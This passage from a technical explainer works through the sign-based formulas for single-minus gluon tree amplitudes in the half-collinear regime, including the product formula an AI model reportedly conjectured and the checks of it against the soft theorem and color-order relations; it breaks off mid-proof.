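which add up to zero. The brackets are [12] = −6, [23] = −1, [34] = −4 and [41] = −9. All four signs are −1, so the amplitude is ½ (1 + 1) = 1. The recursion itself gives the same answer. Both gaps compare brackets of equal sign, so V̄ = (−1)(−1) = 1 and V = 0.

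The other function matters for different momenta. With λ̃₁ = (1, 2), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (0, 1) and λ̃₄ = (−2, −3), the four brackets are 2, −1, −2 and 1. The two brackets in each gap now have opposite signs, so V̄ = 0, V = 1 and the amplitude is −1.

*Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (Serrani and Skvortsov, 2026) derives the same formula directly from diagrams. It starts from the equations of self-dual Yang–Mills theory, where four gluons in a given order have only two diagrams. In the first, gluons 1 and 2 merge and the resulting line meets 3 and 4. In the second, 2 and 3 merge first. The ordinary fractions in the two diagrams cancel, as in the textbook argument, leaving only the spike that the iε produces in each internal line. The first diagram contributes sg₁₂ sg₃₄ and the second sg₂₃ sg₄₁, so each term of equation (30) comes from one diagram. One sign in each product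 comes from the internal line, and the other from rewriting the delta functions for conservation of momentum.

Serrani and Skvortsov also show how much the amplitude depends on the iε rule, which sets how to treat the point where a denominator vanishes. Physicists sometimes use other rules, such as the one that describes waves traveling only forward in time. Under a different rule, each of the two terms gains a factor that depends on the momentum of its internal line, so the amplitude can change. Guevara and colleagues use the standard Feynman rule for all the values in their preprint and mention that other authors have considered alternatives in Klein space.

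### Why the answers are whole numbers

The formulas always give whole numbers, even though they contain the fractions ½, ¼ and ⅛. The fractions come only from replacing step functions with signs. In the recursion, V and V̄ are always +1, −1 or 0, and the preamplitudes start from 1 and 0, so adding and multiplying them can only produce whole numbers. Brandhuber and colleagues give a shorter reason, that each sign is +1, −1 or 0, but this is not quite enough on its own, because half of +1 or −1 is not a whole number.

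We can see the amplitude jump as brackets pass through zero by keeping λ̃₂ = (1, 0) and λ̃₄ = (1, 5) from the first example, setting λ̃₃ = (1, t), and adjusting λ̃₁ to keep the sum zero. The brackets are [12] = −5 − t, [23] = −t, [34] = t − 5 and [41] = t − 10.

| t | sg₁₂ | sg₂₃ | sg₃₄ | sg₄₁ | A₁₂₃₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −5 | + | + | − | − | −1 |
| −5 to 0 | − | + | − | − | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | − | − | − | − | 1 |
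| 5 to 10 | − | − | + | − | 0 |
| above 10 | − | − | + | + | −1 |

Guevara and colleagues call the regions where the amplitude is constant "chambers" and the places where a bracket vanishes "walls". On a wall, the formula can give a fraction. For example, [34] is zero at t = 5, and if we take its sign to be zero too, the amplitude is ½, halfway between the values on the two sides.

With more gluons there are more walls. A bracket such as [12,34] divides the circle of gluons into three groups of neighbors: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and all the rest. Because momentum is conserved, it does not matter which two of the three groups go in the bracket. Each different bracket therefore corresponds to a choice of three cuts among the n gaps in the circle, which gives 4 brackets for four gluons, 10 for five and 20 for six.

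### Five gluons

The five-gluon formula comes out most directly if one leaves out gluon 5 instead of gluon 1, as Appendix B does. The amplitude depends only on the cyclic order, so the result is the same. Of the eight ways to cut the list 1, 2, 3, 4, four contain a pair and the uncut list gives zero. That leaves 1|2|3|4, 123|4 and 1|234, with

A₁₂₃₄₅ = V̄₁₂₃₄ − V₁₂₃₄ − sg₄₅ V₁₂₃ − sg₅₁ V₂₃₄.

Conservation of momentum has already turned sg₁₂₃,₄ into sg₄₅ and sg₁,₂₃₄ into sg₅₁. When one replaces the step functions by signs, the difference V̄ − V gives four products, and each of the last two terms gives another four. Four of these twelve products cancel in pairs. The other eight make up equation (31):

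A₁₂₃₄₅ = ¼ ( sg₅₁ sg₃₄ sg₂,₃₄ + sg₅₁ sg₂₃ sg₂₃,₄ − sg₅₁ sg₂,₃₄ sg₂₃,₄

+ sg₄₅ sg₂₃ sg₁,₂₃ + sg₄₅ sg₁₂ sg₁₂,₃ − sg₄₅ sg₁,₂₃ sg₁₂,₃

+ sg₅₁ sg₄₅ sg₁₂,₃₄ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg₁₂,₃₄ ).

A five-gluon example keeps λ̃₂, λ̃₃ and λ̃₄ from the first numerical example, adds λ̃₅ = (1, 6), and changes λ̃₁ to (−4, −12) to balance the sum. All ten brackets are negative, so each product of three signs is −1. The six terms with a plus sign in front contribute −6 and the two with a minus sign contribute +2, so the amplitude is ¼ × (−4) = −1.

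Five of the eight terms correspond to the five diagrams that contain only three-gluon vertices and keep the gluons in a fixed order. Each diagram contributes the product of the signs at its vertices. In the diagram for the first term, gluons 3 and 4 merge, 2 joins them, and the resulting line meets 1 and 5 at the last vertex. The other three terms do not come from turning every internal line of a single diagram into a spike. Serrani and Skvortsov also mention such additional contributions. These contributions are one reason the formulas grow faster than the number of diagrams. For six gluons, there are 14 diagrams with only three-gluon vertices, but the formula has 32 terms.

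All the terms come from using parentheses to divide the list 1, 2, 3, 4 into nested groups. Each group has at least two members, and a member is either a gluon or a smaller group. There are eleven ways to do this, but three give no term because the outermost group has an odd number of members, such as (12)34, which has three. Each of the other eight gives one term, a product of signs with one for every gap between neighboring gluons. Within the smallest group that contains the gap, the sign is that of the bracket of everything to the left of the gap with everything to the right. Each inner group with an odd number of members multiplies the term by −1. For example, 1(234) gives −sg₁,₂₃₄ sg₂,₃₄ sg₂₃,₄, which is the third term of the formula, since sg₁,₂₃₄ = sg₅₁.

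### Six gluons, and why not seven

Equation (32), the six-gluon formula, has 32 terms, each a product of four signs, with a factor of ⅛ in front. Some of the signs involve sums of three λ̃ spinors, as in sg₁,₂₃₄.

Six partitions of the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 contribute. One consists of single gluons, three contain a group of three, and two contain a group of four. Multiplying everything out gives 48 products, of which 16 cancel in pairs. None of this is difficult, but a single wrong sign spoils the result. The finished formula is hard to read, and after writing it down, Guevara and colleagues comment, "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!" It also doesn't look symmetric, although the amplitude must stay the same when every gluon moves one place around the circle.

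The preprint has no general formula for seven gluons, but the same rule gives the number of terms.

| Gluons | Partitions that contribute | Different signs | Signs per term | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
| 7 | 11 | 35 | 5 | 140 |

The recursion also becomes more complicated at seven gluons. Up to six, every preamplitude that contributes is 1 or minus a single V. The seven-gluon amplitude depends on the preamplitude of a run of five, which contains preamplitudes of runs of three, so one has to substitute a long expression into another before anything cancels.

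The number of terms in these formulas, which describe one color order at a time, grows exponentially with the number of gluons. It increases by a factor of about 4.4 from six gluons to seven, and by about 4.6 from seven to eight, where there are 640 terms. For very large numbers of gluons, the factor approaches 5.8. OpenAI says that the complexity of this expansion grows superexponentially, which is true of the diagrams for the full amplitude but too strong for these formulas.

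Seven-gluon amplitudes would have been easy to calculate numerically. *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* reports that Ronald Kleiss and Hans Kuijf had already done this for ordinary amplitudes with the Berends–Giele recursion, and the preprint's version of the recursion needs only signs and whole numbers. But the physicists lacked a formula short enough to show a pattern, and there was little reason to expect a pattern to appear in 140 terms when none had appeared in 32.

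## How did four cases become a formula for any number of gluons?

The six-gluon formula has 32 terms and holds for all half-collinear momenta, but a formula for only some of those momenta can be much shorter. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro first found short products for three to six gluons that hold when one gluon comes in and the others go out, then guessed the general formula from them.

### The decay region

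In the preprint's coordinates, each gluon has λ̃ = ω(1, z̃). Guevara and colleagues define R₁ as the region where, in some frame of reference, ω₁ is negative and ω₂, …, ωₙ are positive. A gluon with negative ω is incoming, so in R₁ gluon 1 decays into the other n − 1.

The words "in some frame" matter because observers in Klein space can disagree about which gluons are incoming, whereas observers in ordinary spacetime all agree on the sign of a particle's energy. A change of frame in Klein space can rotate the plane that contains the λ̃ spinors, which can change the sign of ω, the first component of λ̃. Drawing each λ̃ as an arrow from the origin of a plane gives a way to check for R₁ without choosing a frame. The momenta are in R₁ if some straight line through the origin separates arrow 1 from all the others.

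The first numerical example for four gluons had

λ̃₁ = (−3, −6), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 1), λ̃₄ = (1, 5).

The vertical axis separates arrow 1 from the rest, so these momenta are in R₁. The second example, in which V was 1 and V̄ was 0, had λ̃₁ = (1, 2), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (0, 1) and λ̃₄ = (−2, −3). Those momenta are outside R₁ because arrow 1 points between arrows 2 and 3, so any line that has 2 and 3 on one side also has 1 on that side.

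Restricting the momenta to R₁ has two useful consequences. The first concerns z̃₁. Since the λ̃ spinors add up to zero, −ω₁ is the sum of the outgoing ω's, and

z̃₁ = (ω₂z̃₂ + ω₃z̃₃ + … + ωₙz̃ₙ) / (ω₂ + ω₃ + … + ωₙ).

This is a weighted average of the outgoing z̃'s. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point this out for the analogous gravitational process in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*. All the weights are positive, so z̃₁ must lie between the smallest and largest outgoing z̃. In the example, the three weights are equal, so z̃₁ = (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.

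Many signs also now depend only on the order of the z̃'s. Since [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ), the sign sg_ij for two outgoing gluons is +1 if z̃ᵢ is larger than z̃ⱼ and −1 if it is smaller. If gluon 1 is involved, the negative ω₁ reverses this, so sg₁ⱼ is +1 when z̃ⱼ is larger than z̃₁. Signs like sg₂,₃₄ still depend on the ω's, because the sign is determined by whether z̃₂ is larger or smaller than the ω-weighted average of z̃₃ and z̃₄.

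### Why the four-gluon amplitude factors

For any half-collinear momenta, the four-gluon amplitude is V̄₂₃₄ − V₂₃₄, where

V̄₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁),

V₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₂₃ − sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ − sg₄₁).

Each of these is a product, but in general their difference isn't. In R₁, however, V₂₃₄ is always zero.

To see why, suppose V₂₃₄ is not zero. Then sg₂₃ and sg₁₂ must be opposite, which in R₁ means z̃₂ lies between z̃₁ and z̃₃. Likewise, sg₃₄ and sg₄₁ must be opposite, which means z̃₄ lies between z̃₁ and z̃₃. So z̃₂, z̃₃ and z̃₄ are all on the same side of z̃₁, which is impossible because z̃₁ is their average.

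Only V̄₂₃₄ is left, so in R₁

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁).

This product is equation (36) of the preprint. It is more useful than the general formula ½ (sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄) because its form carries over to more gluons. Multiplying it out gives four terms, while the general formula has only two, so anyone looking for the fewest terms would stop at the general formula.

### From 32 terms to four factors

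The preprint gives these formulas for R₁, numbered (35) to (38):

A₁₂₃ = ½ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ⅛ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₅₁)

A₁₂₃₄₅₆ = ¹⁄₁₆ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)(sg₅₆ + sg₆₁)

The three-gluon formula is the old result in a new form, because [12] and [23] are equal and half the sum of their signs is sg₁₂.

With five gluons, it helps to go back to the recursion. If one leaves out gluon 1, it gives

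A₁₂₃₄₅ = V̄₂₃₄₅ − V₂₃₄₅ − sg₅₁ V₂₃₄ − sg₁₂ V₃₄₅.

The four-gluon argument used only the fact that the average of three outgoing z̃'s lies between them, so it also shows that V₂₃₄ and V₃₄₅ are zero here. V₂₃₄₅ is also zero, by a longer argument that works for any number of gluons.

This leaves V̄₂₃₄₅, which has one factor for each of the three gaps in the list 2, 3, 4, 5. The factor for the gap between 3 and 4 depends on the signs of [34] and [23,45]. The second bracket equals [1,23] because λ̃₄ + λ̃₅ = −λ̃₁ − λ̃₂ − λ̃₃. If the two brackets have the same sign, the factor is that sign, and otherwise it is zero, so it equals ½ (sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃). The other two gaps give the other two factors of (37) in the same way.

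The six-gluon formula shrinks the most. The general formula has 32 terms built from 20 different signs, while the product has four factors containing eight signs. Multiplying out the product gives 16 terms, so part of the reduction comes from terms that disappear and part from factoring. For five gluons, all of the reduction comes from factoring, because the general formula and the multiplied-out product both have eight terms. The terms themselves are different, since the general formula contains ten signs and the product only six. The two formulas always agree in R₁ but can differ elsewhere.

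For this reason, ordinary algebra can't turn one into the other. Expanding brackets and collecting terms treats the signs as independent variables, but in R₁ some combinations of signs never occur. For four gluons, the condition is

(sg₂₃ − sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ − sg₄₁) = 0,

and someone simplifying the formula has to notice this condition before using it. With six gluons there are many more conditions, and most of them don't help. In OpenAI's announcement, Arkani-Hamed calls finding a simple formula "fiddly" and says he had long suspected that computers could automate it. He considers this example especially well suited to modern AI tools.

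### Reading off the general formula

The preprint writes the products in a form that does not yet follow a single rule. The second factor is sg₃₄ + sg₄₁ for four gluons, but sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃ for five and six. The last factor always seems to be an exception, because it contains the sign of a bracket between the last gluon and gluon 1.

Conservation of momentum removes the exception. For four gluons, λ̃₂ + λ̃₃ = −λ̃₁ − λ̃₄. Taking the bracket of λ̃₁ with both sides gives

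[1,23] = −[14] = [41],

because [11] is zero. So sg₄₁ is the same as sg₁,₂₃, and the last factor for four gluons is identical to the second factor for five and six. In the same way, sg₅₁ = sg₁,₂₃₄ for five gluons and sg₆₁ = sg₁,₂₃₄₅ for six. After these replacements, the four formulas line up:

| Gluons | In front | Factor 2→3 | Factor 3→4 | Factor 4→5 | Factor 5→6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ½ | sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂ | | | |
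| 4 | ¼ | sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂ | sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃ | | |
| 5 | ⅛ | sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂ | sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃ | sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄ | |
| 6 | ¹⁄₁₆ | sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂ | sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃ | sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄ | sg₅₆ + sg₁,₂₃₄₅ |

(Here sg₁,₂ is just sg₁₂ with a comma.) Every row repeats the one above it and adds a factor. The new factor is the sign for the last two gluons plus the sign for gluon 1 with all the gluons from 2 up to the second-to-last. Continuing the table to n gluons gives

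A₁…ₙ = 2²⁻ⁿ ∏ (sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ + sg₁,₂…ₘ), with m running from 2 to n − 1.

This is equation (39), the formula GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured. For seven gluons, it adds the factor sg₆₇ + sg₁,₂₃₄₅₆, so it has five factors instead of the 140 terms the general recursion would produce.

Anthropic describes GPT-5.2's contribution as pattern recognition over structured symbolic output. That fairly describes the second step, guessing the general formula, because anyone with the table could write down the next row, and the guess takes one line. But it understates the first step, finding the short forms. The pattern wasn't visible in the 32 terms, and shortening them requires conditions on the signs that hold throughout R₁ but not in general.

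The result is close to the single-minus counterpart of the Parke–Taylor formula that Lupsasca and his coauthors had wanted, though it holds only in R₁. Both formulas are single products that gain one factor with each extra gluon. But the Parke–Taylor formula varies smoothly with the momenta, while the R₁ formula can only give −1, 0 or 1. Each of its n − 2 factors is a sum of two signs, so it equals −2, 0 or 2, and the power of two in front divides each factor by 2.

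Equation (39) assumes the coordinates in which every λ has the form (1, z), because rescaling a gluon's λ and λ̃ changes sums such as λ̃₂ + λ̃₃. Brandhuber and colleagues rewrite the signs to work with any scaling by multiplying each λ̃ᵢ in a sum by ⟨ri⟩, where r is a fixed reference spinor.

### A rule about averages

The product formula amounts to a simple rule about the numbers z̃₂, …, z̃ₙ. The rule uses a running average of these numbers, weighted by ω and taken over the outgoing gluons in color order. After the last gluon, the average equals z̃₁.

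Factor m of the product concerns the step from gluon m to gluon m + 1. The sign sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ is +1 if z̃ goes down in this step and −1 if it goes up. The sign sg₁,₂…ₘ is +1 if the running average over gluons 2 to m is above z̃₁ and −1 if it is below. The factor is nonzero only if the two signs agree, so the step has to go down if the running average is above z̃₁ and up if it is below.

The amplitude is zero if any step goes the wrong way. Otherwise, each upward step contributes a factor of −1 and each downward step a factor of +1, so the amplitude is 1 for an even number of upward steps and −1 for an odd number.

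In the four-gluon example, the outgoing z̃'s are 0, 1 and 5, and z̃₁ = 2. The running average starts at 0, which is below 2, so the first step has to go up, and it does, from 0 to 1. The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, still below 2, and the second step also goes up, from 1 to 5. With two upward steps, the amplitude is 1. The formula also gives 1, because all four signs are −1 and ¼ × (−2) × (−2) = 1. The recursion gave 1 too.

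Adding a fifth gluon with λ̃₅ = (1, 9) requires changing λ̃₁ to (−4, −15) to keep the sum zero, so z̃₁ = 15/4 = 3.75. The running averages before the three steps are 0, 0.5 and 2, all below 3.75, and z̃ goes up each time, from 0 to 1 to 5 to 9. Three upward steps give −1. The general formula with eight terms also gives −1, because all ten signs are −1, as in the earlier five-gluon example.

The steps can go in different directions. In another color order, the same four outgoing momenta have z̃'s of 0, 9, 1 and 5. The first step has to go up, and it goes from 0 to 9. The running average is then 4.5, which is above 3.75, so the next step has to go down, and it goes from 9 to 1. The average is now 10/3, which is below 3.75, so the last step has to go up, and it goes from 1 to 5. There are two upward steps, so the amplitude is 1.

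In this example, the bracket [12,34] is exactly zero, so the momenta sit on one of the walls in the general five-gluon formula. But the bracket's sign appears in two terms, sg₅₁ sg₄₅ sg₁₂,₃₄ and sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg₁₂,₃₄, which cancel for these momenta, so the amplitude doesn't change at the wall. Throughout R₁, the four brackets whose signs the product formula leaves out can change sign without changing the amplitude.

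### One decay in six color orders

A full amplitude combines many color orders, and the rule shows how the result depends on the order. Here are all six orders of the outgoing gluons in the four-gluon example, with z̃₁ = 2 throughout. Each step has two entries, the required direction and the actual direction.

| Outgoing z̃'s in color order | First step | Second step | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
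| 0, 1, 5 | up, up | up, up | 1 |
| 0, 5, 1 | up, up | down, down | −1 |
| 1, 0, 5 | up, down | up, up | 0 |
| 1, 5, 0 | up, up | down, down | −1 |
| 5, 0, 1 | down, down | down, up | 0 |
| 5, 1, 0 | down, down | down, down | 1 |

The momenta of the particles are the same in every row, but the amplitude takes all three possible values.

The rule also explains the jumps in the earlier example, where λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, t), λ̃₄ = (1, 5) and the amplitude changed at t = −5, 0, 5 and 10. All these momenta are in R₁. At t = 0 and t = 5, z̃₃ passes one of its neighbors, so a step changes direction. z̃₁ = (5 + t)/3 passes z̃₂ at t = −5 and z̃₄ at t = 10, so the required direction changes at those two values.

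When t = 8, the outgoing z̃'s are 0, 8 and 5, and z̃₁ = 13/3. The running average after two gluons is 4, slightly below z̃₁, so the amplitude can be nonzero only if the second step goes up. It goes down from 8 to 5, so the amplitude is zero.

Tripling ω₃ while keeping the three outgoing directions fixed gives λ̃₃ = (3, 24) and λ̃₁ = (−5, −29). Gluon 3 then raises the running average to 6, but z̃₁ rises only to 5.8, so the second step now goes down. With one upward step and one downward step, the amplitude is −1. The amplitude therefore depends on how the gluons share the energy as well as on their directions, so the formula must include the ω's.

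### Outside the decay region

Outside R₁, the product formula can be wrong. Take

λ̃₁ = (−2, −2), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (−1, −1), λ̃₄ = (2, 3).

These add up to zero. Arrow 3 points in exactly the same direction as arrow 1, so no line can separate them, and the momenta are not in R₁. The four brackets are [12] = −2, [23] = 1, [34] = 1 and [41] = −2. The general four-gluon formula gives

½ (sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄) = ½ (−1 − 1) = −1,

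but the product formula gives

¼ (−1 + 1)(1 − 1) = 0.

The difference comes from the function V, which vanishes in R₁ but equals 1 here.

A relabeled version of the formula still works in this case. Guevara and colleagues use the amplitude's cyclic symmetry to get a product formula for each region R_k, in which gluon k is the only incoming one. The momenta above are in R₂, since some line has arrow 2 on one side and the other three on the other. Moving every label in (36) up by one gives

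¼ (sg₂₃ + sg₃₄)(sg₄₁ + sg₂,₃₄) = ¼ (1 + 1)(−1 − 1) = −1,

which is correct. Gluon 1 still has minus helicity here, even though gluon 2 is the incoming one. That makes no difference, because the stripped amplitude doesn't depend on which gluon has the minus.

For four gluons, the regions R₁ to R₄ cover everything except special alignments. To see this, rotate a line about the origin through half a turn and count the arrows on one side of it. If there are two arrows on each side to begin with, the count becomes one or three as soon as the line passes an arrow, and then one gluon is alone on its side. (The exceptions are momenta with arrows in exactly opposite directions, where the line can pass two at once.)

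With five gluons, this is no longer true. Take

λ̃₁ = (2, 0), λ̃₂ = (−2, 1), λ̃₃ = (1, −2), λ̃₄ = (1, 2), λ̃₅ = (−2, −1).

The arrows point roughly toward the corners of a regular pentagon. Any line through the origin that avoids the arrows has two of them on one side and three on the other, so these momenta are in none of the five regions. The five brackets of neighboring gluons are negative, and the five brackets that involve sums are positive. With these signs, all eight terms of the general formula contribute +1, so the amplitude is 8/4 = 2.

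The product formula can only give −1, 0 or 1, so no relabeling can make it produce this number. Momenta like these require the recursion or the long formulas. In the February preprint, Guevara and colleagues mention a longer formula for momenta outside R₁, which they leave for another publication. They also think it entirely possible that better variables would give a simpler expression than theirs, perhaps even outside the decay region.

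## Why trust a pattern seen in four cases, and how was it proved?

If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight chord, the chords divide the inside into regions. One point gives 1 region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. The doubling is a coincidence, and six points give 31 regions, or fewer if three chords cross at the same place. When no three do, the number of regions is 1, plus one for every chord, plus one for every crossing, and each set of four points gives one crossing. That is 1 + 10 + 5 for five points and 1 + 15 + 15 for six.

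GPT-5.2 Pro had four cases to generalize from, three gluons to six. They are better evidence than four numbers would be, because each is an exact formula that holds throughout the decay region R₁. But the guess begins at seven gluons, where the recursion first involves a preamplitude that contains others: the one for a run of five gluons contains those for shorter runs. If the pattern held in the first four cases only by accident, this is a likely place for it to fail.

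Guevara and colleagues tested the formula against laws that all gluon tree amplitudes obey, and OpenAI's internal model proved it for every n.

### The soft theorem

A particle is "soft" when its energy is close to zero. By Weinberg's soft theorem, an amplitude with one soft particle is the amplitude without that particle, multiplied by a simple factor. For a color-ordered gluon amplitude, the factor depends only on the soft gluon and its two neighbors.

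In the usual version of the theorem, each neighbor contributes a fraction. For half-collinear momenta, the ordinary parts of the two fractions cancel and the iε leaves a spike, just as in the toy sum 1/(b + iε) + 1/(−b + iε). The stripped amplitude then satisfies

A₁…ₙ → ½ (sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sgₙ₁) A₁…ₙ₋₁ as ωₙ → 0.

The product formula passes this test almost on sight. Its last factor, together with one of the factors of ½, is

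½ (sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sg₁,₂…ₙ₋₁).

As in the smaller cases, conservation of momentum makes [1,2…n−1] equal to [n1], so this is exactly the soft factor. Gluon n affects the other factors only through λ̃₁, which has to balance the sum, and this effect disappears as ωₙ goes to zero. This leaves the product formula for n − 1 gluons. The argument covers every n, which checking more individual cases could not do.

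For a numerical check, take the four-gluon example in which the outgoing gluons have z̃ = 0, 1 and 5 and the amplitude is 1. Add a soft fifth gluon with λ̃₅ = (0.01, 0.09), so that z̃₅ = 9. Then sg₄₅ and sg₅₁ are both −1, so the soft factor is −1 and the theorem predicts an amplitude of −1. The averaging rule also gives −1, because the running averages 0, 0.5 and 2 are all below z̃₁ ≈ 2.02 and all three steps go up. If λ̃₅ is (0.01, 0.03) instead, sg₄₅ becomes +1 and the soft factor is zero. The product formula also gives zero, because the last step now goes down, from 5 to 3, where the rule requires it to go up.

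Guevara and colleagues say that the other outgoing gluons need some more work. Suppose gluon k is soft and lies somewhere in the middle of the list. It appears in two factors of the product. Because it carries almost no ω, it hardly moves the running average, so both factors contain the same sign s = sg₁,₂…ₖ₋₁. Write a = sgₖ₋₁,ₖ and b = sgₖ,ₖ₊₁ for the soft gluon's brackets with its neighbors, and c = sgₖ₋₁,ₖ₊₁ for the neighbors' bracket with each other. The product formula contains

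¼ (a + s)(b + s),

while the soft theorem requires

¼ (a + b)(c + s).

When multiplied out, the two expressions are the same except that the first has ab + 1 where the second has (a + b)c. If a and b are opposite, ab + 1 and (a + b)c are both zero. If a and b are equal, z̃ₖ lies between the z̃'s of its neighbors, so c has the same sign as a and b, and both are 2. This case relies on the fact that in R₁ the signs for outgoing gluons follow the order of their z̃'s.

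Gluon 1 is the exception, because in R₁ it brings in all the ω that the others carry away, so it can't become soft unless they all do.

### Tests that compare color orders

The eight color matrices of the gluons don't include the identity matrix. A ninth particle with the identity as its color matrix would behave like a photon and would not interact with gluons, so any amplitude that includes it must be zero. Multiplying by the identity changes nothing, so the color factor is the same wherever this particle sits among the others. The color-ordered amplitudes for its different positions must therefore add up to zero. Since color-ordered amplitudes don't depend on color, the sum must also be zero for an ordinary gluon. Physicists call this U(1) decoupling, after the symmetry group of the photon.

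With four gluons, moving gluon 1 through the other three gives

A₁₂₃₄ + A₁₃₄₂ + A₁₄₂₃ = 0.

To test the product formula, take the same momenta as before:

λ̃₁ = (−3, −6), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 1), λ̃₄ = (1, 5).

| Amplitude | First factor | Second factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁₂₃₄ | sg₁₂ + sg₂₃ = −2 | sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃ = −2 | 1 |
| A₁₃₄₂ | sg₁₃ + sg₃₄ = −2 | sg₄₂ + sg₁,₃₄ = 2 | −1 |
| A₁₄₂₃ | sg₁₄ + sg₄₂ = 2 | sg₂₃ + sg₁,₄₂ = 0 | 0 |

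Each value is a quarter of the product of the two factors, and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as required.

The Kleiss–Kuijf relations go further. Ronald Kleiss and Hans Kuijf, who also did the early seven-gluon calculations, found that every color-ordered tree amplitude is a sum of amplitudes in which two chosen gluons are neighbors, up to signs. For five gluons, this reduces 24 color orders to 6 independent ones. The five-gluon example in the preprint,

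A₁₂₃₄₅ + A₁₂₃₅₄ + A₁₂₄₃₅ + A₁₄₂₃₅ = 0,

is just U(1) decoupling with gluon 4 as the one that moves. A relation that moves two gluons is

A₁₂₅₃₄ = A₁₂₄₃₅ + A₁₄₂₃₅ + A₁₄₃₂₅,

where gluons 1 and 5 are neighbors in every term on the right.

If the outgoing gluons 2 to 5 have equal ω's and z̃ = 0, 1, 5 and 9, then z̃₁ = 3.75. The left side has z̃'s in the order 0, 9, 1, 5, which gives an amplitude of 1. On the right, the order 0, 5, 1, 9 gives 0 because the second step goes the wrong way. The order 5, 0, 1, 9 gives 1, and 5, 1, 0, 9 gives 0. The relation holds, since 1 = 0 + 1 + 0. The preprint's own example also holds for these momenta, since −1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0.

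### Reading the order backwards, and starting elsewhere

Reversing the color order should multiply an amplitude by (−1)ⁿ. For the product formula this is easy to prove. In the reversed list, the step from gluon m to m + 1 becomes a step from m + 1 to m, and its factor is

sgₘ₊₁,ₘ + sg₁,ₘ₊₁…ₙ.

The first sign flips because the bracket is antisymmetric. The second flips because λ̃ₘ₊₁ + … + λ̃ₙ = −λ̃₁ − (λ̃₂ + … + λ̃ₘ). So all n − 2 factors change sign, which multiplies their product by (−1)ⁿ⁻² = (−1)ⁿ.

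Cyclicity is less straightforward, because the product formula singles out gluon 1. Relabeling extends the formula to the other regions R_k, but where two regions overlap, their different products must give the same number. Guevara and colleagues call the relabeling trivial, which is only partly true given this requirement.

The four-gluon momenta above are an example. They are in R₁, but they are also in R₄, because the line through the origin and the point (2, 3) has arrow 4 on one side and the other three arrows on the other. The formula for R₄ is

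¼ (sg₄₁ + sg₁₂)(sg₂₃ + sg₄,₁₂).

All four signs are −1, so the result is 1, the same as the R₁ formula gives. Such overlaps are common. With four gluons, one of the three outgoing z̃'s is always alone on its side of z̃₁, so tilting the line slightly isolates that gluon instead of gluon 1.

Brandhuber and colleagues later proved that the stripped amplitude has a property that nobody had used to find the formula. The momenta, drawn end to end, form a closed polygon. For every n, the stripped amplitude, in a version adapted to any scaling of the spinors, doesn't change under an inversion of the space that contains the polygon. The tree amplitudes of a closely related supersymmetric theory were already known to have this symmetry, called dual conformal symmetry, but the usual proof doesn't apply to half-collinear momenta.

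### What the tests can miss

These tests are strong evidence because they come from general properties of gluons, not from the pattern in the first four cases. An accidental pattern would probably fail them.

But these checks don't prove the formula. The identities that compare color orders are all linear, so a formula that gave twice the correct value, or always gave zero, would also pass them. The soft theorem fixes the overall size, but it only applies when one gluon has almost no energy. A stripped amplitude is constant within each chamber, and some chambers don't come near any soft limit, so the theorem can't be used to check the formula there.

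The five-gluon momenta that point toward the corners of a pentagon are in a chamber of this kind, and their amplitude is 2. If one of the gluons could become soft without leaving the chamber, the soft theorem would make the amplitude equal to a soft factor times a four-gluon amplitude. Each of those is −1, 0 or 1, so their product can't be 2. No gluon can therefore become soft within the chamber, and checking the soft theorem wouldn't reveal a wrong value there. The product formula doesn't apply to these momenta, because they lie outside R₁, but they illustrate the kind of error the test can miss.

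The proof in the preprint starts from the recursion and shows that nearly everything in it is zero in R₁. This is more direct than building a proof from the tests, which would require showing that only one formula can pass them all.

### Step 1: V vanishes

V and V̄ both compare the signs of two brackets at every gap in a list. One is the bracket of the two neighbors on either side of the gap, and the other is the bracket of everything to the left with everything to the right. V is zero if the signs match in at least one gap, and V̄ is zero if they are opposite in at least one gap. The proof first shows that V is zero for any list of two or more outgoing gluons.

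Cut the list 2, …, n between gluons j and j + 1. Let Ω_L be the sum of the ω's to the left of the cut and z̃_L the ω-weighted average of the z̃'s there, and define Ω_R and z̃_R in the same way for the right. The two brackets to compare are

[L,R] = Ω_L Ω_R (z̃_L − z̃_R) and [j,j+1] = ωⱼ ωⱼ₊₁ (z̃ⱼ − z̃ⱼ₊₁).

In R₁ the ω's of the outgoing gluons are all positive in a suitable frame. The brackets therefore have the same sign exactly when

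(z̃_R − z̃_L)(z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ)

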